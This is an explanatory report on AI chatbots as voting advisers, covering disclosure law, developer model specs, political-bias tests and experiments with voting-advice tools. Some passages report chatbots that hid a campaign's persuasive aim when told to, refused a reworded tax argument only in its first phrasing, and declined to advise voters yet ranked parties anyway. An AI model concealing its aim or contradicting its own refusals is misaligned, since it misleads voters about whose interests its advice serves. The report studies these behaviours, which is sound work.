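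A campaign's chatbot can mislead without saying anything false. It could give ten accurate facts in favour of Measure K and leave out the tax's burden on poorer households. A voter who knows the chatbot's instructions should still believe that the tax is half a cent, since the measure's text confirms it, but should suspect that the best arguments against the measure are missing. Disclosing the campaign's intent gives the voter a reason to look for them. A warning that the chatbot "leans left" is much vaguer, and could lead a conservative to doubt the tax rate as well.

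The harder case is a model that leans one way without anyone having instructed it to. Not telling users about the lean, so that they keep trusting the model's accurate corrections, would be a mistake. They would lose a fair reason for caution and might trust the system even less after finding out. But the disclosure should focus on the kind of answer that shows the lean. If a model tends to favour one party when choosing between candidates, voters need to know that when they ask for a recommendation, and much less when they ask for a registration deadline.

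### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act became applicable on August 2, 2026, two days after Rauchfleisch and Jungherr finished collecting their data. As they describe it, providers must make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, are told that it is one. The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, requires more disclosure. Political advertisements must be labeled as such and name their sponsor. If the advertiser uses personal data to choose who sees an advertisement, recipients must also be told the main criteria and logic used to select them.

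Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the political advertising rules offer a better model for persuasive AI chatbots, although those rules do not govern chatbots. The table compares the two sets of rules with the disclosure the researchers tested.

| What a voter would learn | Article 50 | Political advertising rules | The disclosure tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the adviser is an AI | Yes | No | Yes |
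| Who is paying for the message | No | Yes | Only that it was "a campaign" |
| Why they were chosen to receive it | No | Yes, if personal data was used | No |
| What the chatbot has been told to argue | No | No | Yes |
| Which way the model leans | No | No | No |

Extending the advertising rules to chatbots would help most when a campaign runs the chatbot. It would do little for someone like Mia Taylor, who asked a general-purpose chatbot for advice. No campaign had paid for Claude to back Karen Bass, so there was no sponsor to name. She would have benefited from an account of Anthropic's instructions and evidence of how Claude treats candidates from different parties.

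Even a rule requiring disclosure of both who instructs the system and which way it leans would need enforcement. A campaign could break the rule just by instructing its chatbot to hide its aim, since the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did so when instructed.

### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. It introduced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, and another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers who build products on its models direct those products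 within them, and users direct the model within whatever limits remain.

Under an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from October 2025, a developer's instructions override a user's, and users may not know that a developer has given any (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI promises "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior" in its own products, and encourages but does not require outside developers to offer the same. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with the old one and finds that the order of authority is essentially the same, with no change to the set of principles that contains this promise.

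So a voter can learn a good deal about ChatGPT from the Model Spec, but very little about a voting assistant that another organisation has built on the same model. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was one such assistant. In five of ten trial runs, OpenAI's model refused to argue for one of their policies, a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". When the researchers changed the wording to "even if some lower-income individuals may pay more tax", the model argued for it in all ten runs.

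Objectivity is also only a default. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the user-level rules of an earlier version of the spec, so a developer or user could override it. In October 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson still described ChatGPT as objective "by default" in political conversations.

The current Model Spec has several new pages on how a model should use past conversations and other context. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should work this information in silently or naturally where it can. That may make conversation smoother, but voters can't correct for an influence that the chatbot has been told not to point out. The guidance also conflicts with what people told the Meta forum, where large majorities accepted the use of past conversations only if the chatbot informs them.

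### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes two ways the company teaches Claude to treat political viewpoints even-handedly. During training, it rewards responses that reflect a chosen set of values and traits. It then adds explicit instructions on political neutrality to the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation on Claude.ai.

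Anthropic also tests the result before it releases a model. The test gives the model requests from opposing sides of the same topic. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one request is to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and another is to argue that it weakens it. A model that writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other scores poorly. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic has published the method and the test questions so that others can repeat the test. It is also working with three outside organisations on a broader review that includes political conversations.

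Companies have their own reasons to do well on such tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was promoting its neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". DiGiuseppe and Robison also cite a Reuters story from December 2025 about a US plan to make companies measure political bias in AI they sell to the federal government. These incentives are a good reason for someone else to check Anthropic's scores, though they don't make the scores wrong.

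### Four tests, four meanings of neutral

In October 2026, a design studio called Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%. The two models agreed less than 10% of the time. Local opinion made only a small difference. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

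OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested its developer interface, and that this does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Ukrainian news story *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the consumer apps declined to choose, which gives the objection some force. But Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, found that simple prompts could get the apps to choose, and that their choices largely matched the earlier results. Developers also build products on the interface that Convovo tested.

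In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a study by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, 160 people in five states asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same election questions in the last days before the midterms. Each person asked twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. A chatbot's answers vary even when the settings stay the same, and repeating the questions meant the researchers could subtract that ordinary variation.

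With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect from a preliminary analysis. It made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. This kind of slant is difficult to notice from a single account, though a user can switch memory off and ask again.

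According to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, OpenAI's own test measures whether ChatGPT presents political opinions as its own, amplifies a user's emotional language or covers a contested topic one-sidedly. The article objects that OpenAI never defines "bias".

| Test | What a neutral chatbot would do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answer requests from opposing sides equally well |
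| OpenAI | Avoid opinions of its own, emotional amplification and one-sided coverage |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | Give people the same answer whatever their party |
| Convovo | Not obvious, since it had to choose |

A chatbot could pass one of these tests and fail another. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, slightly above Claude. A year later, Grok 4's successor, Grok 4.7, chose Republicans 92% of the time when Convovo made it pick. The model may have changed in between, but the two results would be compatible even if it hadn't, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still prefer one.

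### Who is behind the advice?

One German interviewed by Zhu and colleagues wanted to know the vested interests of a chatbot's makers, and another wanted an outside company to certify the chatbot as neutral. Published rules, published system prompts and independent audits each meet part of these requests.

| What is published | What a voter can learn from it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's rules | How the company wants its models to behave | Whether they behave that way, and what other organisations tell them to do |
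| The system prompt | The standing instructions for one product | Any lean from training, and what the chatbot remembers about the user |
| An independent audit | How the chatbot behaved in a particular test | Who wanted that behaviour, and how the chatbot behaves after an update |

A published system prompt would be the most useful of the three for detecting a hidden campaign. If a voting assistant were instructed to favour Measure K, anyone who read its prompt would know, and a journalist or an opposing campaign could read it on behalf of voters who don't. But a prompt that asks for neutrality is only weak evidence that the assistant is neutral. Anthropic and OpenAI both aim for balance, and a lean from training could persist despite any instruction against it.

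Showing users such a prompt to reassure them also carries a risk. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, a short display of good intentions made a chatbot seem more trustworthy. Telling users "This assistant has been told to be neutral" could easily have the same effect.

None of the three covers an owner's donations or government contracts. Voters would need a separate disclosure for those, and it would have to be complete. Altman has given to both parties' causes, and DiGiuseppe and Robison made ChatGPT look hostile to either side by choosing which donation to mention.

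### Can anyone certify a chatbot as neutral?

People who think so can point out that an auditor can test for slant without deciding which party is right. The auditor changes one thing that shouldn't matter, such as the party label on a candidate's record, and sees whether the answer changes. The Princeton researchers did something similar with real accounts, without OpenAI's help, by switching memory on and off. Such tests have a clear standard, outsiders can repeat them, and they can detect slants too small for any single user to notice.

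Sceptics can reply that equal treatment can be unfair, since an equally strong case for both sides misleads people when most of the evidence supports one. In Convovo's test, picking Democrats in exactly half of the races would have been neutral only if the two parties' candidates suited the person asking equally well, and the question included nothing about that person's values. The result would also depend on how many questions the testers chose to ask about each topic, because a chatbot could look balanced on taxes and lopsided on immigration.

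Graders disagree as well, even when they apply the same test. For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed although one was pleasant and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A chatbot that politely dodges conservative requests could therefore get a good score from one grader and a bad one from another. OpenAI has the same problem with its Model Spec. It calls the document "inherently underspecified", so whether an answer is judged to follow it depends partly on which model is the judge.

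The sceptics are right that no one can certify a chatbot as neutral overall, because no test covers every topic and people who disagree about politics will often disagree about what a balanced answer looks like. But it could still be possible to certify something narrower, such as whether a chatbot describes the same voting record differently when the party label changes. That is a factual question, and a Republican and a Democrat could accept the same answer to it.

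A general badge reading "certified neutral" could do harm. DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that chatbots are persuasive partly because people perceive them as neutral. If warnings of bias make accurate and inaccurate claims alike less persuasive, a badge might make both more persuasive, though nobody seems to have tested this. It would be better for an auditor to publish the specific result, such as "Changing the candidate's party changed the description in 6 of 200 tests", along with the chatbot's version, the date, and whether its memory was on.

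## Have voting advice tools with these features served voters better?

Voting advice applications avoid part of the argument about neutrality because they use a fixed rule that gives everyone with the same answers the same recommendation. Researchers have recently added chatbots to these applications and built other election chatbots that answer from party documents or nonpartisan guides. Some experiments with these chatbots tested sources, explanations and two-sided arguments on voters shortly before an election.

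### How the match works

People used the Dutch voting advice application StemWijzer 9.1 million times before the 2023 parliamentary election (van Veggel, Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2026, *Enhancing Voting Advice Applications*). It showed 30 statements, such as that people aged 65 and over should travel free on trains. Users could agree or disagree with each statement, choose neither, or skip it. StemWijzer then compared their answers with the parties' positions and gave a percentage for each party.

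In its simplest form, the calculation is:

Match = statements on which the voter and the party give the same answer ÷ statements the voter did not skip

"Neither" counts as an answer, so it can match a party that also chose "neither", while a skipped statement isn't counted. This matters when voters don't understand a statement, as in this made-up example.

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B |
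|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the sales tax to repair roads | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Allow taller buildings downtown | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Make buses free | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Introduce a land value tax | Doesn't know what it means | Neither | Agree |
| Set up a municipal utility | Doesn't know what it means | Neither | Disagree |

If the voter skips the last two statements, Party B wins by 100% to 67%. If the voter chooses "neither" for both, Party A wins by 80% to 60%.

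Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout (2026), in *In Pursuit of Informed Voters*, cite evidence that people use the two options interchangeably. They also cite a think-aloud study in which voters had trouble understanding about six of 30 statements but rarely looked anything up. Wording can also affect answers. *Issue framing in online voting advice applications* gives the example that more people will tolerate a Ku Klux Klan meeting when a question presents it as a matter of free speech than when it is presented as a threat to public order.

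A distorted match can affect how people vote. In experiments during the 2024 UK general election, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues found that using a conventional voting advice application shifted people's party preferences towards the advice they received and influenced their votes.

A chatbot can do three different jobs here:

| The chatbot's job | A typical question | What decides the recommendation |
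|---|---|---|
| Explain a statement | "What is a land value tax?" | The fixed rule |
| Answer from chosen documents | "What does Party A say about buses?" | Nothing; the voter decides |
| Give the advice | "Which party should I vote for?" | The language model |

### Explaining the statements

Kamoen and colleagues tested the first job by adding a chatbot to a copy of StemWijzer. Beside each statement, users could click for the meaning of a term, the current situation, or up to three arguments on each side. They could also type questions. AI recognised what they were asking, but the researchers had written every answer in advance.

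The first two studies took place before the 2023 Dutch election and compared this version with one that had no explanations. Study 1 had 93 participants, almost all university students. Study 2 had 144 people recruited in places such as hairdressers and tattoo shops, whom the researchers grouped by education and interest in politics.

| Without chatbot → with chatbot | Study 1 | Study 2, lower education and interest | Study 2, higher education and interest |
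|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived knowledge (1–7) | 4.12 → 4.68 | 4.36 → 4.79 | 4.06 → 4.94 |
| Quiz answers right, of 7 | 3.02 → 3.11 | 2.37 → 2.69 | 3.94 → 4.08 |
| Statements answered "neither" or skipped | 18.8% → 13.6% | 20.0% → 15.2% | 14.7% → 12.0% |

People with the chatbot felt they knew more, but their quiz scores were not significantly higher in either study. They took a side on more statements, although this difference was statistically significant only in Study 1. In Study 1 they also felt better informed to vote (4.78 against 3.72 out of 7), which is worrying if they had learned nothing.

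However, the quiz was a weak test of what people learned. Participants judged whether statements such as "no CO2 is currently stored underground in the Netherlands" were true, while the questions about perceived knowledge covered things like understanding the parties' positions. People could have learned about the parties without scoring better on the quiz. "Don't know" also counted as wrong, so someone who guessed every answer would average 3.5, more than most of the groups scored.

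Many participants probably never saw the relevant facts. They clicked to see information about the current situation on 24% of statements in Study 1 and about 10% in Study 2. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference in Study 1 runs from 0.5 questions worse to 0.6 questions better, so the study could have missed a modest gain. *I Need a CAVAA* (Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2022) describes an earlier experiment with 229 people that did find a rise in factual knowledge, but its two versions had different layouts and there was no election at the time.

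Study 3 tested whether the explanations had to come from a chatbot. Before the 2024 European election, 159 people used either the chatbot or an ordinary page with the same information behind buttons and highlighted words. The two groups' average ratings were within about a quarter of a point of each other on every measure of the tool and of perceived knowledge. People using the page opened the arguments for and against on about 20% of statements, compared with 9% for people using the chatbot.

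Kamoen and colleagues conclude that the information matters more than the chatbot. Their third study had no version without explanations, and it was too small to rule out modest differences. Still, a designer who only needs to explain 30 known statements has little reason to build a chatbot. Fixed explanations are also easier for parties and outsiders to check, because everyone sees the same text.

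A chatbot's main advantage is that people can ask something the designers didn't expect. This one did badly at that, answering 48.1% of typed questions correctly in Study 1 and 27.5% in Study 3. A language model would handle more questions, but the researchers could no longer approve every answer beforehand.

### An AI voter guide in California and Texas

The largest of these experiments on a nonpartisan guide also relied heavily on what people felt or intended. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a chatbot that researchers built to draw on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American elections. They tested it on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. A comparison group used whatever source of election information they preferred.

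*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports that people who used the chatbot rated it as accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the comparison group, they reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party's supporters, and they chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences. According to the paper's abstract, many US adults in a national survey were open to using AI for voter information, though concerns about accuracy and bias remained.

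Neither account reports testing what people learned or checking the chatbot's answers. The accuracy ratings are therefore no stronger evidence than those from the German voters who praised a chatbot with no sources, although Ballotpedia's data is a good starting point.

The closer fit between preferences and candidates is more interesting because it concerns the decision itself. People may have found candidates who shared their views, or they may have changed their views to match a candidate they already liked. Both would produce the same result if the researchers asked about preferences only afterwards.

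Comparing the chatbot with people's usual sources is realistic, but it makes the cause hard to identify. The benefit might come from Ballotpedia's information or from the conversation. A group that read the same Ballotpedia pages without a chatbot would have separated these two effects.

The team plans to test whether VoteMate, another nonpartisan assistant, gives voters the knowledge they need, and to compare its accuracy and neutrality with those of leading language models. Ballotpedia's director of technology operations and VoteMate's chief executive are both on the team, so an independent test would also be useful.

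### The same guide with and without a chatbot

*BallotBot* provides the comparison that the California and Texas experiment lacked. Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 Californians either the state's official voter guide or a chatbot that retrieved its answers from that guide. Each person answered five questions about one of three measures on the November 2024 ballot, with the guide or chatbot open, and earned $0.20 for each right answer. The answers to basic questions were on the guide's first page or two, and the answers to in-depth questions came later.

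The figures for BallotBot in this table add its estimated effect to the average for the guide.

| | Official guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions right | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| In-depth questions right | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Time per basic question | 53 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Time per in-depth question | 68 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Clicked to read about another measure | 6.8% | 11.6% |
| Reopened the source in the following week | 13.1% | 14.4% |

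BallotBot cut errors on in-depth questions by more than half without slowing people down. This is some of the best evidence that a chatbot that draws its answers from a reliable document can help voters find facts. BallotBot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so a similar tool built today might do better.

The paper also says that BallotBot made people better at judging their own performance, because highly confident wrong answers fell by 55%. But wrong answers of all kinds fell by 56%, so people who were wrong may have been just as confident as before.

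The benefit did not last either. A week later, 1,169 of the participants took a short quiz without the guide or the chatbot, and the two groups did equally well. This may not matter much to voters who fill in their ballots with the chatbot open, but it matters more to those who read about a measure a week or so earlier and vote from memory.

Participants could also look up a question of their own that mattered to their vote. They spent about 80% longer on this with BallotBot, which Ash and colleagues interpret as greater engagement. But they were no more likely to report finding an answer, so they may have wasted some of the extra time. BallotBot had no clear effect on whether or how people voted.

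### Learning where the parties stand

Yamil Velez thinks election tools should draw on curated databases, and his team built one that does, called VAA Bot. It talks to users about the issues they care about and retrieves its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Nearly 2,900 American voters under 35 with no party affiliation took part in three experiments (Macdonald, 2026).

The chatbot improved the young participants' knowledge of where the parties stood by about 13 percentage points on issues they cared about and about 4 points on others. It had little effect on which party they preferred or how they intended to vote. Semra Sevi, who led the research, suggests that polarised politics may have put them off both parties. The abstract of an earlier version, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), also reports clear gains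 in knowledge and weaker effects on party evaluations and votes.

By contrast, the UK application that Germann and colleagues studied shifted people's preferences. It showed people which party was closest to them, while the VAA Bot only showed them the parties' positions. This could explain the difference, though UK voters also have more parties to move between.

People may be able to make such gains without a chatbot. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that British people learned about as much from AI as from searching the internet themselves. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, describes this research in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* and reports little evidence that chatbots leave people less informed.

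### Can politicians agree on neutral information?

Someone has to choose the documents that a voting advice tool is built on. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Van Veggel and colleagues conducted 20 interviews in two large Dutch municipalities, 18 with political parties, whose arguments would be in the tool, and two with municipal registrars. The results show what local politicians would accept, which may differ from what voters want.

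| Proposal | Interviews in favour, of 20 |
|---|---|
| A chatbot with buttons and answers written by people | 18 |
| Basing arguments for and against on what the parties say | 16 |
| Showing the parties' positions beside each statement | 14 |
| Showing arguments for and against without party names | 13 |
| Giving sources with the AI's answers | 13 |
| Basing the arguments on independent experts | 5 |
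| Letting AI find the parties' positions in their manifestos | 4 |

In 16 interviews, politicians explicitly opposed letting a language model write answers without restrictions. Most of those who discussed a model limited to preselected sources liked the idea, though one worried about the 5% of answers that might go wrong.

Politicians stand to benefit from some of these preferences. One said that writing the party's own position was a chance to "campaign a little". A party that writes its own text can also leave out an unpopular consequence of its policy that experts might include.

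The interviewees disagreed more about how to choose the arguments. Kamoen and colleagues' chatbot used the arguments that parties made most often, and always gave equal numbers on both sides. One interviewee objected that this method would never include an argument from a more extreme party. Another noticed that even with three arguments on each side, one side could take up four lines and the other three. About half of the interviewees also wanted to leave out emotional arguments, while the rest thought this would misrepresent the debate.

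As a compromise, one interviewee suggested showing a short selection and letting users open the full list. This addresses the objection about extreme parties only for users who open it, and participants in Kamoen and colleagues' studies rarely opened even the short version.

### Reading a bill with its citations

Voters could avoid some of these choices by reading the text of a law themselves. *AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this, which holds 3,653 documents about AI policy, including different versions of bills. Users can ask about a bill, open the cited passage behind an answer, and draft a change to the wording. The system removes factual statements that it can't support with a passage. Users can also choose a "lens", such as a civilian's or a policymaker's view, but every lens uses the same document.

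Twenty-four people who knew little about two AI bills used the system with and without the lenses. When asked what they would change, they mostly raised practical questions, such as what a bill covered and who would enforce it. They took citations as a sign that an answer was based on the bill, but rarely opened them.

This matches the low rates of checking in the experiments on citations, even though participants here only had to expand a passage from the document in front of them to see the source. Making sources easier to open may not be enough to get people to check them. These participants also could not vote on the bills and perhaps had little reason to be suspicious.

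If users rarely check, the system's own checks matter more. Gaikwad and colleagues tested a system that verifies each statement on 360 questions where it first had to find the right documents. It found 83.0% of the relevant evidence on average, compared with 76.5% when they turned off the verification step. In another test, with the documents fixed in advance, it found 99.1%. Finding the evidence is therefore much easier for an assistant that covers a single ballot than for one that searches laws everywhere.

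### When the chatbot picks the party

None of the successful experiments above used a language model to choose a party. General-purpose chatbots did badly when researchers tested them on this task.

In October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared several chatbots with established voting advice applications. The University of Amsterdam (2025) reports that the chatbots ranked either the radical-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. With 15 parties and test voters spread evenly among them, those two parties should come first only about 13% of the time. Some other parties almost never appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

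Liberties, a European civil liberties group, found similar problems in Hungary's 2026 election. Simon reports in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that researchers wrote five sets of views, each matching one party's positions on a Hungarian voting advice application. They gave every set to ChatGPT and Gemini ten times each, asking whom to vote for, and another ten times each asking for percentages, for a total of 200 answers.

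Both chatbots often picked the wrong party. They usually identified supporters of the governing party, Fidesz, correctly, but often directed people with the views of the opposition party, Tisza, to other parties. Tisza later won a two-thirds majority. The chatbots could also give very different percentages for the same question.

A fixed rule does this task perfectly, because a voter who shares all of a party's positions gets a 100% match. The chatbots may have relied on what they had learned about well-known parties instead of comparing the positions one by one. Their failure therefore doesn't rule out using a chatbot to discuss the issues while ordinary software calculates the match.

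Simon also criticises the chatbots for almost ignoring strategic voting and possible coalitions. That is fair, but voting advice applications ignore them too. Mia Taylor could not have learned from an accurate policy match which Democrat was more likely to keep Spencer Pratt out of the runoff.

### Should chatbots give voting advice at all?

Brazil's electoral court banned all chatbot voting advice in March 2026, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026). Liberties wants companies to withhold personalised advice only until their systems meet high standards of accuracy, transparency, consistency and accountability, and to send voters to official sites or trusted applications instead. Erikson prefers independent audits and clearer rules on political advertising, because a ban gives up a tool that can adapt to each voter's level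 of knowledge and interest.

Erikson's argument depends on less engaged voters using chatbots and benefiting from them. There is decent evidence that they can benefit. Young people with no party affiliation learned from the VAA Bot, and Kamoen and colleagues found no sign that their chatbot worked better for people with more education and interest in politics. In the BallotBot experiment, among people who had known little about the measure, those with the chatbot asked for about 6 cents less to answer another question than the guide group, which asked for 47 cents. This happened only among those who had seen their quiz score.

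The evidence that chatbots reach these voters is much weaker, because the researchers recruited people and gave them the tool. In the week when participants could freely use BallotBot or the guide, about one in seven reopened the chatbot, hardly more than reopened the guide. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that undecided American voters were less likely than committed ones to say they would look for information through any of the channels it covered. Chatbots might still do better than guides over time, since many people already have one on their phone.

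Most of the measured benefits came from information, which chatbots could still provide under a ban on recommendations. Erikson is right that losing a good source of political information would be harmful, but these experiments give much less support for letting chatbots keep recommending parties.

Liberties' conditions fit the evidence better. Testers can check consistency by repeating a question, and accuracy by using invented voters whose best match is known, as in Hungary. Current chatbots failed both tests there. But Simon does not specify how accurate a system must be, and without a number, companies and critics could always disagree about whether it had met the standard. Sending voters to a trusted application also helps only if one covers their election, which may not be the case in local races. Chatbots have trouble with local races too. Erikson reports that the Dutch authority found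 chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones before the March 2026 municipal elections.

The poor matches in the Netherlands and Hungary are the best argument for Brazil's ban, but it would be hard to enforce. In Hungary, ChatGPT and Gemini often said they couldn't tell people how to vote and then ranked the parties anyway. A company could remove the ranking and still leave a strong hint. Chris Johnson asked ChatGPT for the most libertarian candidate in Georgia. A ban on recommendations might have stopped it from naming Brad Raffensperger, but stopping it from listing the votes that pointed to him would have been much harder to justify.

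## How can the demands be turned into an interface and a system?

A chatbot's designers have to decide, among other things, whether it names a candidate or only lists voting records. The easiest way to see their other choices is to follow one question through a system. Suppose a voter asks, "Should I vote for this rent cap?" The cap is Proposition R, a fictional measure that would limit rent increases to 3% a year in buildings more than 15 years old. All the figures and quotations about it are also fictional.

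### One question in seven steps

| Step | What the system does | Request it serves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask | Asks how much the voter cares about three effects of the cap | A recommendation that fits the voter | Three questions before the answer |
| 2. Retrieve | Fetches documents under a source policy the voter can read | Sources from recognised institutions | Gaps where the policy rules out a page |
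| 3. Split | Divides its draft into single claims | Links tied to claims | Extra processing time |
| 4. Match | Finds the passage behind each claim | Excerpts from the source | Several seconds, and a longer answer |
| 5. Drop or mark | Removes unsupported claims, or says it found no support | A warning when the chatbot is unsure | Lost detail, or an extra line |
| 6. Argue | Writes the case for and against | Arguments against the user's own view | Roughly twice as much argument to read |
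| 7. Weigh | Applies the voter's values and shows which ones would change the result | The reasoning behind the advice | A sentence or two, and some thought |

### Asking about values

The system first has the voter rate, from 0 to 3, how much it matters that renters can stay in their homes, that builders put up new homes, and that landlords keep buildings in good repair. The voter answers 3, 2 and 1.

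A model given these answers could search mainly for evidence that rent caps help tenants, and write a stronger case for that side. Every sentence might be accurate, but the voter would still get the conclusion they wanted to hear. Designers can reduce this risk by withholding the answers from the model until step 7. Voters with opposite values would then read the same facts and arguments, and only the weighing would differ. The system could also run steps 2 to 6 while the voter answers the questions, so the voter would spend less time waiting.

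The price is that everyone has to read some material they don't care about.

The questions can steer the voter too. In Gaikwad and colleagues' study of AI-Voyager, the system for reading bills, one participant followed a suggested question about what happens to data after 60 days and later proposed a clarification on that point. Similarly, a voter might start to care about repairs because the system asked about them. The interface should at least give voters a space to add something the designers left out, such as the cost of enforcing the cap.

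### Choosing the documents

The system should first check that Proposition R will be on the ballot. In June 2026, Massachusetts' highest court ruled a rent control initiative unconstitutional, which took it off the ballot, as Schofield and Ferland (2026) reported in *Tenants 'blindsided' by Supreme Judicial Court ruling on rent control measure*. After the ruling, a chatbot relying on pages from May could have given well-cited advice on how to vote on a measure that was no longer on the ballot.

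The source policy could be short enough to print beside the answer: "We use the text of the measure for what it does, the city's analysis for costs, and published studies for likely effects. We use a campaign's pages only for what that campaign argues."

Existing tools set different limits on sources. Vote Smart's *Who We Are* describes an assistant, Civic Sage, that uses only the organisation's own verified data. CivicChats, a research chatbot for ballot measures, has vetted information from Ballotpedia and can also search the web.

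A closed collection of sources is easier to check, but it lets a chatbot answer fewer questions. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, gave a climate-writing chatbot 162 curated documents and had it refuse questions they didn't cover. One user called the refusals "hard stops", and another still found outdated sources in the collection. The researchers suggest adding a web search that puts approved, reputable sites first. Questions about a local rent cap would probably require such a search, because a national database may hold little beyond the text of the measure.

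A policy of using "balanced" sources means little until somebody defines balance. When a question names up to four documents, AI-Voyager divides eight passages among them in turn. If one of four documents supported Proposition R's rent cap and three opposed it, this equal treatment of documents could produce two passages for the cap and six against. Giving each side four passages would treat the sides equally, but it would mislead voters if five of the six available studies agreed that rent caps reduce building. The system could instead follow the weight of the evidence, but then somebody has to decide which studies count.

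It may be best to use different rules for different material. The system could give both campaigns equal space for their arguments and describe the studies according to what most of them found. Critics could still dispute the rules, but they would at least know what the rules were.

### Checking the claims

Suppose the draft contains this sentence: "In buildings more than 15 years old, Proposition R would cap rent increases at 3% a year, without slowing construction." The system has to split it into one claim about the cap and another about construction. A careless split could drop the condition about building age, leaving "Proposition R would cap rent increases at 3% a year". The system might then find a passage that seems to support this broader claim.

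Automatic splitting also misses claims. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model extracts claims from scientific text. The model recovered 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked in biomedical abstracts, and 62% of those in a second set, which another model had written. Later checks don't cover any claim that the splitter misses in an answer.

The next step is to match claims to passages. Xu and colleagues' climate-writing chatbot had to copy quotations from its documents, and software then compared the wording. Exact and very close matches got a green underline, partial matches a yellow one, and quotations that shared only a few keywords with the source a red one. Of 1,340 quotations, 84 were yellow or red, and the researchers confirmed that 79 of those were wrong, so the warnings were reliable. But they did not review the 1,256 green quotations.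 If only 2% of those were wrong, about 25 errors would have had a green underline.

Checking a quotation by matching its words to the source can also miss a change in meaning. If the measure reads "The cap does not apply to buildings less than 15 years old", a quotation that drops "not" still has 11 of the 12 words.

A language model can check the meaning instead. In AI-Voyager, the model attaches evidence to each statement it writes, and a separate call to the model judges whether the evidence supports the statement. If it doesn't, the system can search again, up to four rounds. Because the same model writes and checks the statements, it may approve its own misreading. Gaikwad and colleagues say these checks are model judgements and do not establish legal correctness.

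The checks also take time. With them, 95% of questions finished within 15.1 seconds, compared with 9.3 seconds without them. Limiting the system to one round of searching cut this to 4.6 seconds and halved the number of model calls, but it also reduced the average share of relevant evidence found from 83.0% to 73.7%. Most voters could probably wait ten seconds for an answer about their ballot, especially if they are answering the system's questions in the meantime.

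AI-Voyager drops statements that fail the check. Dropping the claim about construction would be a mistake, because the voter would never learn that the system had looked for support and found none. Dropping claims could also favour the side with more money for research, since it could cite documents for more of its arguments. A better rule would be to drop unsupported minor details but mark any unsupported claim that affects the recommendation. Ordinary citations don't mark such claims. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM link statements to sources without indicating which statements are most likely to be wrong.

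### Weighing the result

After writing the arguments for and against, the system combines the likely effects of Proposition R with the voter's three answers.

| Consideration | Likely effect (−3 to +3) | Voter's weight (0 to 3) | Effect × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters can stay in their homes | +2 | 3 | +6 |
| Builders put up new homes | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Landlords keep buildings in repair | −1 | 1 | −1 |
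| Total | | | +1 |

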